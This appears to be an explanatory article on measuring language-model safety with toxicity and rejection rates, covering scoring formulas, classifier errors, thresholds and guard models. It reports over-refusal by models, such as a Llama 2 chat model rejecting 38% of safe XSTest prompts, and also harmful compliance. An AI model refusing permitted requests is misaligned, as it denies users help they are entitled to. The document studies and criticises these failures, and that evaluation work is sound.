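# Toxicity rate and rejection rate as safety metrics for language models, and the errors of classifier-based scoring

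## What toxicity rate and rejection rate measure

Developers and researchers use toxicity rate and rejection rate to describe how safely a language model behaves. The toxicity rate is the share of the model's outputs, on a stated set of prompts, that a classifier scores as abusive or hateful. The rejection rate is the share of prompts that the model declines to answer. Few evaluators have time to read tens of thousands of responses, so a separate program usually labels them. The reported rates therefore reflect that program's mistakes as well as the model's behaviour.

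### From prompts to a percentage

An evaluator picks a prompt set, say 1,000 requests, runs them through the model and keeps one response to each. A scorer then reads the responses. For toxicity the scorer is normally a toxicity classifier, a model that gives a text a number from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be toxic. The evaluator fixes a threshold, say 0.5, and counts the responses above it. With $N$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_N$, a score $s$ and a threshold $\tau$:

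$$\text{toxicity rate} = \frac{\#\{i : s(y_i) > \tau\}}{N}$$

If a classifier scores 30 of 1,000 responses above a threshold of 0.5, the toxicity rate is 3%. Raising the threshold to 0.8 might cut the count to 12 and the rate to 1.2%, even though the model is the same. A toxicity rate means little without its prompt set, classifier and threshold.

The meaning of "toxic" also depends on the classifier. Perspective, Google's service for scoring online comments, defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to drive people out of a discussion. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) reuses this definition as a yes/no question for language models.

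*HRLAIF* (2024), a paper on training chat models with feedback from other models, reports a typical toxicity rate. It uses the ToxiGen dataset's own classifier to score responses to about 6,500 of the dataset's toxic prompts about minority groups. The rate was 1.84% before training. After 360 training steps, it was 0.76% with the standard method and 0.61% with the new one. The gap between the two methods is about ten responses, so a handful of classifier mistakes could reverse their order.

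The rejection rate has a simpler formula:

$$\text{rejection rate} = \frac{\text{prompts that end in a rejection}}{\text{all prompts in the set}}$$

A rejection, which most papers call a "refusal", occurs when the model declines a request or a filter prevents a response. The scorer may be a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry", a guard model, or a judge. A guard model is a language model fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe, and sometimes also as refusal or compliance. A judge is a general language model with written criteria in its prompt.

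Developers want a high rejection rate on harmful prompts, but on benign prompts a high rate is a fault, which the literature calls over-refusal. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026) treats a high rate as good or bad depending on the prompt set. *N-GLARE* (2025) treats a lower rate as more helpful, which is right only if the prompts deserve an answer. The entry on reject rate in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* warns against over-refusal, but its formula divides by all queries without separating harmful from benign ones. Pooling the two can give the same score to models that behave very differently. On an even mix of harmful and benign prompts, a model that rejects 90% of the harmful ones and 10% of the benign ones has a rejection rate of 50%, and so does a model that rejects 10% of the harmful ones and 90% of the benign ones.

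Even among benign prompts, the rejection rate depends heavily on which set is used. *TRIDENT* (2025), a safety benchmark for finance, medicine and law, checks that its high scorers did not simply reject everything, and finds that general models reject under 1% of 2,000 safe prompts in each field. But those prompts are ordinary questions, and few of them look dangerous. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, ran one model, Llama-3-8B, on the benign parts of four datasets. It rejected 2.80% of prompts that came from Wikipedia text and 17.08% of ToxiGen's benign statements about demographic groups, with the other two sets in between.

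### The errors of the scorer

Suppose that careful human readers go through 1,000 responses and find 100 of them toxic. The classifier has scored the same responses. This table (the numbers are invented) is a confusion matrix:

| | Classifier: toxic | Classifier: not toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic to human readers | 80 true positives | 20 false negatives | 100 |
| Not toxic to human readers | 45 false positives | 855 true negatives | 900 |
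| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

A false positive is a non-toxic response that the classifier flags as toxic, and a false negative is a toxic response that it misses. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of toxic responses that the classifier flags. Specificity is the share of non-toxic responses that it does not flag. Precision is the share of flagged responses that are toxic. A classifier that flags 80 of 100 toxic responses and 45 of 900 non-toxic ones has a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 95% (855 of 900), and a precision of 64% (80 of 125).

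Precision can be lower than people expect. This classifier correctly labels 95% of the non-toxic text, but more than a third of what it flags is non-toxic, because there is nine times as much non-toxic text as toxic text. The reported toxicity rate is 12.5%, while the true rate is 10%. The same table works for rejections, with "rejection" in place of "toxic".

Papers differ on which class they treat as positive. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) used a panel of three language models to filter candidate prompts for a benchmark of requests that look dangerous but are not. It treats "safe" as the positive label, so its false positive rate of 16% is the share of toxic prompts that the panel let through. If toxicity were the positive class, the same 16% would be the false negative rate. In the paper's example, 100 of 1,000 candidates are toxic. The panel passes 16 of those and 864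 of the 900 safe ones (96%), so 1.8% of the 880 prompts in the finished dataset are toxic. The dataset is fairly clean despite the mediocre filter because few of the candidates were toxic.

### Why neither rate suffices alone

Rejecting and being toxic are separate properties of a response, so there are four combinations. The examples are invented.

| | Toxic | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | Asked for a joke about a colleague's accent, the model declines and calls the user a pathetic loser. | Asked for a forged prescription, the model replies that it cannot help with that. |
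| Answered | Asked for comments on a poem, the model tells the poet that people like her are too stupid to write. | Asked how to get wine out of a carpet, the model explains how. |

The toxicity rate counts the left-hand column and the rejection rate counts the top row. Neither depends on whether the prompt deserved an answer: "I cannot help with that" is right for the forged prescription and absurd for the carpet. (Some responses straddle the rows, and *FalseReject* (2025) gives safe partial compliance a class of its own.)

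A model that politely rejects every prompt has a toxicity rate of zero, so the toxicity rate alone cannot show whether a model rejects too much. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) calls a model that rejects everything "perfectly harmless but also completely useless". Its test suite has 250 safe prompts that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, such as a question about where to buy a can of coke, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Meta's report, *Llama 2* (2023), puts the toxic share of its chat models' output on ToxiGen at effectively 0%, the lowest of any model it compares. On XSTest, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, with its original system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), fully rejected 38% of the safe prompts and partly rejected another 21.6%. The XSTest prompts were written to provoke mistaken rejections, so the 38% does not estimate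 how often ordinary users were rejected. Without the system prompt, full rejections fell to 14%.

XSTest also found the opposite failure in an instruction-tuned Mistral model with no safety prompt. The model fully rejected under 1% of the safe requests, but it complied with more of the unsafe requests than any other model tested.

The evidence is mixed on how closely the two kinds of failure are related across models. Cui and colleagues tested 32 models and found a rank correlation of 0.89 between rejecting toxic prompts and rejecting safe ones, so models that rejected more toxic prompts also tended to reject more safe ones. Al Hasan and Biswas audited 21 open-weight models and found a correlation of −0.032 between over-refusal and unsafe output on toxic prompts, which is effectively zero. They conclude that a report with only refusal rates or only toxicity scores is "insufficient by construction".

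These results conflict less than they seem. Cui and colleagues compare rejections of benign prompts with rejections of toxic ones, so a harmless answer to a toxic prompt counts against a model. Al Hasan and Biswas count the same answer as safe. The near-zero correlation also depends heavily on one model, Airavata, which rejected 40.70% of benign prompts on OR-Bench and still gave unsafe output on 11.70% of toxic ones. Recalculating from the per-model OR-Bench results without Airavata gives a correlation of roughly −0.4, a moderate tendency for models that over-refuse more to produce unsafe output less often. There is probably a loose trade-off, then, but individual models depart from it in both directions. Qwen-2.5-7B is low on both measures (0.80% and 0.16%), while DeepSeek-R1-7B rejects only 0.26% of benign prompts and gives unsafe output on 29.71% of toxic ones.

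A model can also have a low harm rate either because it refuses often or because it answers harmlessly. *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, reports that GPT-5 has a higher share of non-harmful outcomes than Gemini 2.5 on every task, and that most of GPT-5's are refusals. In *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models*, Yusuf, Jiang and Park (2026) report low harm with few refusals. Their method steers a model away from known unsafe text while it writes. On one set of adversarial prompts, it cut LLaDA-Instruct's rejection rate from 87.4% to 6.6%, while the share of harmful responses went only from 4.6% to 4.2%. The model may have answered harmlessly instead of refusing, but Yusuf and colleagues caution that their automatic judges may be sensitive to the style of the output. A response that is neither a rejection nor harmful may also be useless.

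In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) sent harmful prompts to six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, and native speakers scored the responses. Qwen3-32B understood only 8% of the Yoruba prompts. It rejected 1% and gave harmful content on 1%, so its low toxicity rate doesn't show that it is safe.

### Over all prompts, or over answered prompts

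Two models each receive 1,000 harmful prompts, and each produces 20 toxic responses. Model A rejects 900 of the prompts and model B rejects 500.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 900 | 500 |
| Answered | 100 | 500 |
| Toxic responses | 20 | 20 |
| Toxicity rate over all prompts | 2% | 2% |
| Toxicity rate over answered prompts | 20% | 4% |

As long as the rejections themselves contain nothing toxic, a simple identity links the rows:

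$$\text{rate over all prompts} = (1 - \text{rejection rate}) \times \text{rate over answered prompts}$$

Model A answers 10% of harmful prompts, and 20% of those answers are toxic. Model B answers 50%, and 4% of those answers are toxic. The models therefore tie on how often a harmful prompt leads to toxic output, at 2%. The toxicity rate among answered prompts is more useful for judging what a model's output is like when it does answer, and that rate is five times as high for A as for B.

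The second comparison can be misleading, though, because A and B answered different prompts. The 100 that A answered may be the ones most likely to elicit abuse from any model, while B's 500 may include many that are unlikely to. A fair comparison would use only the prompts that both models answered.

Anyanwu and colleagues' English results are an example of this. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-32B both gave harmful content on 13% of all prompts, but Gemini rejected 69% of prompts and Qwen 34%, so the harmful share of answered prompts was 41% for Gemini and 20% for Qwen. The human scores cover a sample of around 120 responses per model and language, so Gemini's 41% is based on fewer than 40 answered prompts. It is plausible that Gemini's rate is higher than Qwen's, but the sample is too small to give a reliable ratio between them.

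The same abbreviation can refer to rates with different denominators. Anyanwu and colleagues use HCR for harmful content rate, calculated over answered prompts. Al Hasan and Biswas use it for harmful compliance rate, calculated over all toxic prompts. Researchers must also decide how to count broken output. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) keeps repetitive and uncertain responses in the denominator but counts them as neither refusals nor harmful compliance, so the refusal and harmful compliance rates need not add up to 100%.

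### Toxicity and harmfulness

Toxicity refers to abusive language, such as insults, slurs and expressions of hatred, whereas a response is harmful if it gives someone usable help with something dangerous. A courteous, well-organised guide to emptying a stranger's bank account contains no abuse, so a toxicity classifier will give it a low score. The same is true of a phishing email, which has to be polite to work. If the scoring covers only abusive language, both belong in the bottom right-hand cell of the four-way table above, along with the wine stain example.

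Evaluators need separate criteria to catch hate speech and dangerous instructions. Anyanwu and colleagues' annotators marked a response to a hate-speech prompt as harmful if it used slurs or contained material suitable for hate speech. They marked a response to a request for dangerous instructions as harmful if it gave steps that a person could act on. A scorer built to detect one kind of harm can miss the other. Cui and colleagues chose not to use OpenAI's moderation service as a filter partly because it had no category for illegal or unethical activities.

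Toxicity came first as a metric because early models such as GPT-2 continued a piece of text, so the natural test was to give them the start of a sentence and check whether the continuation was abusive. Chat models follow instructions, so the concern became which instructions they would follow. In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 open safety datasets and counted 9 in the old autocomplete format and 88 made of chat-style questions and instructions. They argue that ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, a large set of sentence openings, do not reflect how people use chat models. Yet in the 29 model releases they checked, both were among the five open datasets that developers reported most often, each appearing in three releases.

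Meta's reports show how safety metrics have been changing. *Llama 2* reports the share of toxic outputs on ToxiGen, along with the percentage of responses that human raters judged to be safety violations. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a violation rate and a false refusal rate, and acknowledges that Meta's largest model achieved a lower violation rate than an open competitor in exchange for more false refusals.

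The terminology has not kept up with what papers measure. Cui and colleagues call harmful requests "toxic prompts", and *HRLAIF* uses the share of toxic responses as a measure of harmlessness in general. Yusuf and colleagues give their models prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and score the output with Llama Guard 3, a guard model that works from a list of hazards. They call the result an attack success rate, which was 38.4% for one unmodified model. Scoring the same outputs with a toxicity classifier would have given a toxicity rate, and quite possibly a very different number.

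## From model outputs to a toxicity rate

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) measures how often models such as GPT-2 produce abusive text when they continue a sentence from the web. Most later toxicity rates follow the same procedure: choose prompts, sample continuations, score them, apply a threshold and aggregate the results. Later evaluators have changed the settings at every step but have usually kept the same name for the result.

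### Choosing prompts and sampling continuations

The prompts came from the OpenWebText Corpus, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Gehman and colleagues scored its sentences with Perspective and took 25,000 from each quarter of the 0-to-1 scale, 100,000 in all. Then they cut each sentence in half, kept the first half as a prompt, and scored each half separately. They labeled the prompts that scored 0.5 or more as toxic (about 22,000) and the rest as non-toxic (about 77,000).

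The sentences were drawn evenly across score ranges because abuse is fairly rare online, and a random sample would have contained too little of it to study. But a quarter of the sentences were chosen because they scored above 0.75, so an average over the whole set is a poor estimate of toxicity in ordinary use. Evaluators therefore usually report results for toxic and non-toxic prompts separately.

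*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, 2022), a benchmark of 30 models, uses both RealToxicityPrompts and BOLD, a milder set of prompts made from the first six to nine words of Wikipedia articles. HELM also finds very little toxicity in what the models write for its everyday tasks, such as summarising news. A model can therefore have a high toxicity rate on RealToxicityPrompts and still write almost nothing toxic when summarising.

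A language model normally draws each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a probability distribution, so one prompt can produce many different texts. Gehman and colleagues drew 25 continuations per prompt, each up to 20 tokens long. They used nucleus sampling with p = 0.9, which draws each token from the most likely ones that together make up 90% of the probability and excludes the rest.

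Other papers sample differently. *GLaM* (2021), on a large Google model, kept the 25 continuations but used 10,000 prompts and allowed up to 100 tokens per continuation. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a multilingual successor to the original dataset, drew 10 continuations of up to 512 tokens. Longer text is more likely to contain an insult, and *Aya Model* (2024), on a multilingual chat model, tracks output length to check whether it affects toxicity scores.

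HELM reduced the procedure to 1,000 prompts with five continuations each, which leaves 5,000 texts to score per model instead of the 2.5 million in the full original protocol.

### Three aggregates from the same scores

Each prompt now has several scores, and there are three common ways to summarize them. Let $s_{ij}$ be the score of continuation $j$ of prompt $i$, with $N$ prompts, $K$ continuations per prompt and a threshold $\tau$.

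$$\text{expected maximum toxicity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j s_{ij}$$

$$\text{toxicity probability} = \frac{\#\{i : \max_j s_{ij} > \tau\}}{N}$$

$$\text{toxic fraction} = \frac{\#\{(i,j) : s_{ij} > \tau\}}{N K}$$

Expected maximum toxicity is the highest toxicity score among a prompt's continuations, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. Gehman and colleagues introduced both metrics. Toxic fraction, HELM's main metric, is the share of all continuations that count as toxic. Of the three, only toxic fraction matches the definition of a toxicity rate given earlier.

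Take two prompts with five continuations each (the scores are invented).

| | Scores | Highest | Above 0.5 | Above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.12, 0.48, 0.55, 0.64, 0.91 | 0.91 | 3 | 1 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.52 | 0.52 | 1 | 0 |

The expected maximum toxicity is (0.91 + 0.52) / 2 = 0.715. At a threshold of 0.5, both prompts have at least one toxic continuation, so the toxicity probability is 100%. Four of the 10 continuations are toxic, so the toxic fraction is 40%. At a threshold of 0.7, only the continuation that scored 0.91 counts as toxic.

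| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected maximum toxicity | 0.715 | 0.715 |
| Toxicity probability | 100% | 50% |
| Toxic fraction | 40% | 10% |

So the same ten texts can yield a headline figure of 100% or 10%. (*PolygloToxicityPrompts* adds a fourth aggregate, the plain average of all scores, which here is 0.387.)

The number of continuations matters as much as the threshold. *Aya Model* points out that expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability both rise with more samples, because every extra draw is another chance of a high score. Gehman and colleagues found that the expected maximum toxicity of GPT-2 with no prompt was 0.44 over 25 generations and 0.65 over 100. Scoring errors accumulate in the same way as real toxicity, because one false positive among 25 continuations is enough to mark a prompt as toxic. Figures from 25 continuations therefore cannot be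 compared with figures from five or ten. The toxic fraction does not systematically rise with more samples, which only make it more precise.

With non-toxic prompts, GPT-2 had a toxicity probability of 48%, meaning that for 48% of prompts, at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. The fraction of all continuations that were toxic was almost certainly far lower. If every prompt carried the same chance $q$ of a toxic continuation, the chance of at least one in 25 draws would be $1 - (1-q)^{25}$, and setting this to 0.48 gives $q \approx 2.6\%$. The risk surely varies between prompts, so the average must be higher than that. At the extreme, a model that always produces toxic text on 48% of prompts and never on the rest would have a toxic fraction of 48%. A toxicity probability of 48% is therefore compatible with any toxic fraction from about 2.6% to 48%.

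Which figure is more useful depends on the application. The developer of an autocomplete tool that shows several suggestions at once may care about the most toxic one, and *GLaM* warns that even one toxic suggestion in 100 is likely to be a serious problem. The toxic fraction is easier to interpret when comparing how often models produce toxic text.

*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) replicated HELM's results and found that its toxic fraction departs from the original protocol in several ways. HELM's default request sets top-k to 1, which restricts the model to its most likely token at each step. On services where this setting takes precedence, the five continuations are probably identical. HELM then counts identical toxic texts once but still divides by five. A model that gives the same toxic continuation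 five times therefore gets a toxic fraction of 20% on that prompt, while the formula above would give 100%.

HELM also uses Perspective's score for the first passage that Perspective picks out, whereas the original protocol uses the score for the whole text. Pozzobon and colleagues conclude that HELM's figures are not comparable with those of papers that follow the original protocol closely. Comparisons within HELM are safer but not fully reliable, because the top-k setting may affect only some providers' models.

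### What a score of 0.7 means

There are good reasons not to read a Perspective score as the share of human moderators who would consider a text toxic, although this reading is natural and common. For example, *aiXamine* (2025), a platform for testing the safety of language models, says that a score of 0.7 means 7 out of 10 moderators would consider the text toxic.

Perspective's published definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave the discussion. A reader can object to a comment without expecting anyone to leave over it. The training labels do not follow the definition exactly, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a critical review of 241 papers that use or study the service. The instructions let annotators label a comment toxic if it met either condition alone.

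The other reason is calibration. Scores are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that 70% of texts scoring about 0.7 are labeled "toxic". A classifier can rank texts well without being calibrated. Gehman and colleagues cite an AUC of 0.97 for Perspective, meaning that a randomly chosen toxic comment outscores a randomly chosen non-toxic one 97% of the time. Halving every score of a calibrated classifier would ruin its calibration without changing its AUC.

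Perspective's developers calibrated it with isotonic regression, which uses labelled texts to fit a curve from the raw score to the share of toxic texts at that score. The curve never falls as the raw score rises. Gehman and colleagues cite this calibration as their reason for reading the score as a probability of toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues call the same scores uncalibrated because Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs Perspective, normalised them on a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic.

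These positions are easier to reconcile than they look. A score that Jigsaw fitted on an even split can be a perfectly good probability for text with an even split. It stops being one when the mix changes. If $s$ is the score and $\pi$ is the true share of toxic text in a new collection, Bayes' rule gives the adjusted probability:

$$p = \frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi + (1-s)(1-\pi)}$$

With $\pi$ = 50%, the formula returns the score unchanged. If only 5% of a model's outputs are toxic, a score of 0.7 corresponds to a probability of about 11%, and a text needs a score of 0.95 to have a 50% chance of being toxic. The formula assumes that toxic and non-toxic texts look the same in both collections and only their proportions differ. Chatbot answers are not much like newspaper comments, so the formula is more useful as a warning against reading scores as probabilities than as a way to correct them.

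Even on the balanced dataset, a score of 0.7 would not necessarily mean that 70% of readers object to a text. If ten texts all score 0.7, seven in ten readers might object to each one, or every reader might object to seven of the texts and no reader to the other three. The scores are equally well calibrated in both cases, but only in the first do they equal the share of readers who object to each text.

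The score reflects the classifier's confidence that a text is toxic, not the severity of the toxicity. A text scored 0.9 may well be milder than one scored 0.6. Because expected maximum toxicity averages raw scores, a model that produces crude but harmless swearing could get a worse result than one that makes veiled threats.

Hartmann and colleagues, citing 2023 work by Talas and Hutchings, report that Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of its input, a limit missing from its documentation. That is about 80 or 90 words of English, enough for the 20-token continuations of the original protocol. But a 512-token continuation, the maximum in *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, is roughly 2,000 characters, so if the limit applied there, up to three quarters of the text went unscored.

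Splitting the text avoids this problem. *Toxicity Begets Toxicity* (2025), a study of political podcasts, scores long stretches of speech in chunks and keeps the highest score. The drawback is that a longer text has more chunks, and so more chances of a high score.

Gehman and colleagues checked Perspective against their own judgement. Three of them labelled 100 documents from the web and 100 texts by GPT-2. Their agreement with Perspective was 88% on the web documents and 80% on the GPT-2 texts, and the correlation with its scores was 0.83 and 0.65 respectively. With 100 texts in each sample, the gap in agreement could be partly chance, but a gap would be expected because Perspective was trained on comments by people. The GPT-2 results are the more relevant ones here because a toxicity rate is calculated from model outputs.

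### Where the thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7 came from

The 0.5 threshold goes back to *RealToxicityPrompts*. If the score is a probability, a text scoring above 0.5 is more likely toxic than not, so the threshold looks neutral. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) adopted it along with the rest of the protocol, and so did *Aya Model* and *PolygloToxicityPrompts*. *aiXamine* still used it in 2025.

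The even split undermines that justification. Setting $s = 0.5$ in the formula above gives $p = \pi$, so a score of 0.5 leaves the probability that an output is toxic at the base rate. If 5% of the outputs are toxic, an output that scores 0.5 has a 5% chance of being toxic.

Higher thresholds come from content moderation. *Toxicity Begets Toxicity* takes its threshold of 0.7 from the advice on supporting human moderators in Perspective's documentation. *The Constant in HATE* (2024), a study of Reddit comments, also credits the documentation but uses 0.75. Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, a help page for comment-hosting software, gives a default of 0.8. Someone whose comment exceeds it gets a warning and a chance to rewrite. If the new version is still above the threshold, it goes to a moderator.

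In a moderation queue, a wrong flag annoys a commenter and takes up a few seconds of a moderator's time. Nobody reviews the flags behind a toxicity rate, so every wrong one is included in the published number. A threshold that suits a moderation queue is therefore not necessarily right for measurement.

A few researchers have checked their threshold against other labels. *Toxicity Begets Toxicity* gave GPT-4o the podcast segments that scored above 0.7, and it labelled 86% of them toxic. If GPT-4o's labels are reliable, few of these segments were false positives, but the test can't show that 0.7 is better than 0.6 because it left out the toxic segments that scored lower. *Sadness, Anger, or Anxiety* (2023), a study of Twitter replies, tested thresholds in steps of 0.1 against a hand-labelled sample. Accuracy was highest at a threshold of 0.6, where it reached 95%, compared with 58% at 0.1.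 The 95% is probably a little optimistic, because the study chose the threshold on the same sample it used to measure accuracy.

The right threshold for tweets may not be right for chatbot output. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw's recommended thresholds were valid for particular collections and tasks, but researchers applied them to others, often without reporting which threshold they had used. An evaluator who is unsure which threshold to use can report the rate at two or three, since this requires no new scoring.

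### The scorers in use in 2025 and 2026

Perspective dominated this kind of evaluation for years. Hartmann and colleagues counted 61 papers that used it to evaluate language models. HELM's designers chose it over newer, possibly more accurate detectors because researchers had studied its limitations thoroughly. Others moved away from it. *Whispering Experts* (2024), a paper on making models less toxic, kept the 25 continuations but switched to another classifier because Perspective's model can change without notice. Jigsaw plans to end the service on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

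The alternatives differ in what they read, in who decides what counts as harmful, and in what they return.

| Scorer | What it reads | Who defines harm | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | One short text | Jigsaw, in fixed attributes | A score from 0 to 1 for toxicity, and others for insult, threat, profanity and so on |
| Detoxify | One text | Jigsaw, through the labels in its training data | Scores from 0 to 1 |
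| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | Whatever the user submits, as one input | OpenAI, in thirteen fixed categories | A flag and a score for each category |
| Llama Guard | The prompt, or prompt and response | A list of hazards in its instructions, which users can edit | Safe or unsafe, with the hazard category |
| ShieldGemma | The prompt, or prompt and response | The user, in a written guideline | Whether the text violates the guideline |
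| WildGuard | Prompt and response | Its developers, through training | Three labels: harmful request, refusal, harmful response |
| Qwen3Guard | The prompt, or prompt and response | Its developers, through training | A safety label |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Whatever the user submits | The user, in a written policy | The label that the policy asks for, with reasoning |

Evaluators normally give Perspective, Detoxify and the moderation endpoint only the response. That is often enough, since an insult is abusive whatever came before it. But if a user asks whether immigrants deserve to be beaten up and the model answers "Yes, every one of them," the answer contains nothing abusive by itself. A guard model that also takes the question as input might catch it. An evaluator could paste the question and answer together for Perspective, but then the user's words would raise the model's toxicity score.

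Detoxify is the closest open replacement for Perspective. It uses a similar definition of toxicity because its training data came from three public competitions that Jigsaw ran. It covers seven languages, while Perspective covers eighteen. According to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic regardless of the author's tone or intent. Detoxify is convenient for continuing an old series of toxicity rates, but a threshold of 0.5 is not equivalent across the two classifiers.

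A written policy gives evaluators more control because they can specify exactly which harm to measure, such as slurs but not swearing. The toxicity rate then depends on the policy as well as the model that applies it. Hartmann and colleagues object that people track versions of these prompts no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked versions of its models. Two laboratories could both report a toxicity rate "according to gpt-oss-safeguard" but have measured different things because they used different policies.

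Few independent accuracy figures are available, and most of them measure something other than how well a scorer detects toxic responses. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* compares all of these scorers except Perspective and Detoxify. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, describes the analysis as independent but produced it in partnership with NVIDIA, which has several guard models in the comparison. Each model classified 7,232 prompts from three public datasets, and the main result is an average F1 score. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are.) The test included no responses, so any slot for the assistant's answer in a guard model's template stayed empty. The benchmark therefore ranks the models on spotting harmful requests, and a model that is good at this may still be mediocre at judging answers.

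The comparison's results also depend on the policy. Artificial Analysis wrote a single guideline for ShieldGemma that covers more than the model's four advertised categories, and a different guideline might well have changed its rank.

Perspective's results in independent tests depend heavily on the kind of text. Agreement was 80% on GPT-2's texts and accuracy was 95% on Twitter replies, but Hartmann and colleagues cite a study of tweets by members of the US Congress in which Perspective's F1 score against human labels did not exceed 0.33 at any threshold. Those labels were for political incivility, which is not quite what Perspective is meant to detect, but researchers had been using the tool for that purpose.

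OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on its own model, gpt-oss-safeguard, gives the larger version an F1 score of 79.3% and the smaller version 79.9% on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts to a chatbot. In an internal test with several policies at once, the larger version matched the reference label for every policy on 46.3% of texts. Requiring every label to match lowers the score. With five policies and independent errors, for instance, 46.3% would correspond to about 86% accuracy on each policy. OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform a model that reasons from a written policy.

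## Which texts toxicity classifiers misjudge

Toxicity classifiers tend to flag harmless text that contains words common in abuse, and to miss abuse that avoids those words. Both errors come largely from the training process. Developers collect online comments, have people label each one as toxic or not, and train a model to predict the labels from the text. Jigsaw has published about 160,000 labelled comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and about 2 million from Civil Comments, a comment platform that closed in 2017. A model can fit this data by relying on any word that is more common in the toxic comments, even if the word isn't rude.

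Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, audited five commercial moderation services in 2024, on English text only. (Hartmann also led the 2026 review of Perspective.) Perspective's errors varied enormously between the four datasets in the audit:

| Dataset | Kind of text | Harmless texts flagged | Hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | Long comments, explicit abuse | 3.3% | 20.9% |
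| HateXplain | Short posts, explicit abuse | 42.3% | 20.6% |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | Real posts, implied stereotypes | 21.8% | 55.0% |
| ToxiGen | Partly machine-written statements, implied hate | 1.2% | 75.4% |

Half of the ToxiGen statements in the audit are hateful, but with these error rates Perspective would report a toxicity rate of about 13%. It would report a rate of 42% for a collection containing only harmless posts like those in HateXplain. Perspective did best on Civil Comments, which is unsurprising because Jigsaw published that dataset. Some of the other errors are debatable because HateXplain's labels concern hate speech, which is narrower than toxicity. A post that is merely rude counts as harmless there, even though it may meet Perspective's definition of toxic.

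### Harmless text with suspicious words

The best-known false positive is the sentence "I am a gay man". According to Hartmann and colleagues' review, Dixon and colleagues reported in 2018 that sentences like it scored as toxic in Jigsaw's early evaluations merely because they named an identity.

The likely cause is that people often name the group they are abusing. In HateXplain, 85% of the sentences containing one of the audit's neutral words for a minority group had a hate label. On data like that, a classifier could flag every sentence with the word "gay" and be right most of the time. If only 1% of a chatbot's sentences with the word were hateful, the same rule would be wrong 99% of the time.

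In their audit, Hartmann and colleagues replaced the word for a minority group with the word for the corresponding majority group and changed nothing else in the sentence, so any change in the score had to come from that word. Sentences with "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than the same sentences with its counterpart, enough to lift a text from 0.3 to above a threshold of 0.5. Words for LGBTQIA+ people raised the score in every service, but words for Latinx people mostly lowered it slightly, so the effect is not simply a penalty for mentioning a minority.

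Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, found similar effects for groups that Western bias tests rarely cover. Perspective gave "You are a Tamilian!" a score of 0.74 and "You are a Californian!" 0.17. They then inserted words from tweets in seven countries into 33 template sentences, and asked people in each country how offensive the words were. Raters in India did not find words that raised Perspective's scores, such as "muslim" and "feminist", significantly more or less offensive than words that barely affected the scores. Raters in Nigeria did find the score-raising words more offensive, so the results there were less clear.

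The effect of an identity word also depends on the threshold, since raising a score by 0.2 changes a text's label only if the score was already close to the threshold. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, ran nine hate speech detectors with thresholds chosen to maximise overall F1. Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, including one that begins "Gay people are awesome". The problem did not appear in the results of an earlier study with different thresholds, and Becker and colleagues attribute it to their own choice of thresholds, which evidently worked well on average but very badly for texts about gay people.

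African-American English raises a different problem, because the labels themselves may be wrong. Sap and colleagues documented in 2019 that academic classifiers flag the dialect disproportionately, and Hartmann and colleagues' review reports the same pattern for Perspective. If annotators mistake a friendly remark in an unfamiliar dialect for a rude one, a classifier that reproduces their labels perfectly will reproduce the mistake. Jigsaw's own research found that the identity of raters affects how they label comments about identity. It is hard to tell how much this contributes to Perspective's errors on dialect, because Jigsaw has not documented who its annotators were. (Developers who filter training data with such a classifier remove the same text from what their models learn.)

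Reclaimed slurs, counterspeech and quotation are also hard to classify because they can use the same words as an attack. Members of a group may use a slur for themselves, and people who object to abuse often repeat it. A reader needs to know who is speaking and why to distinguish these uses from an attack. Perspective scores only the text, so it must give the same sentence the same score whether or not it is an attack.

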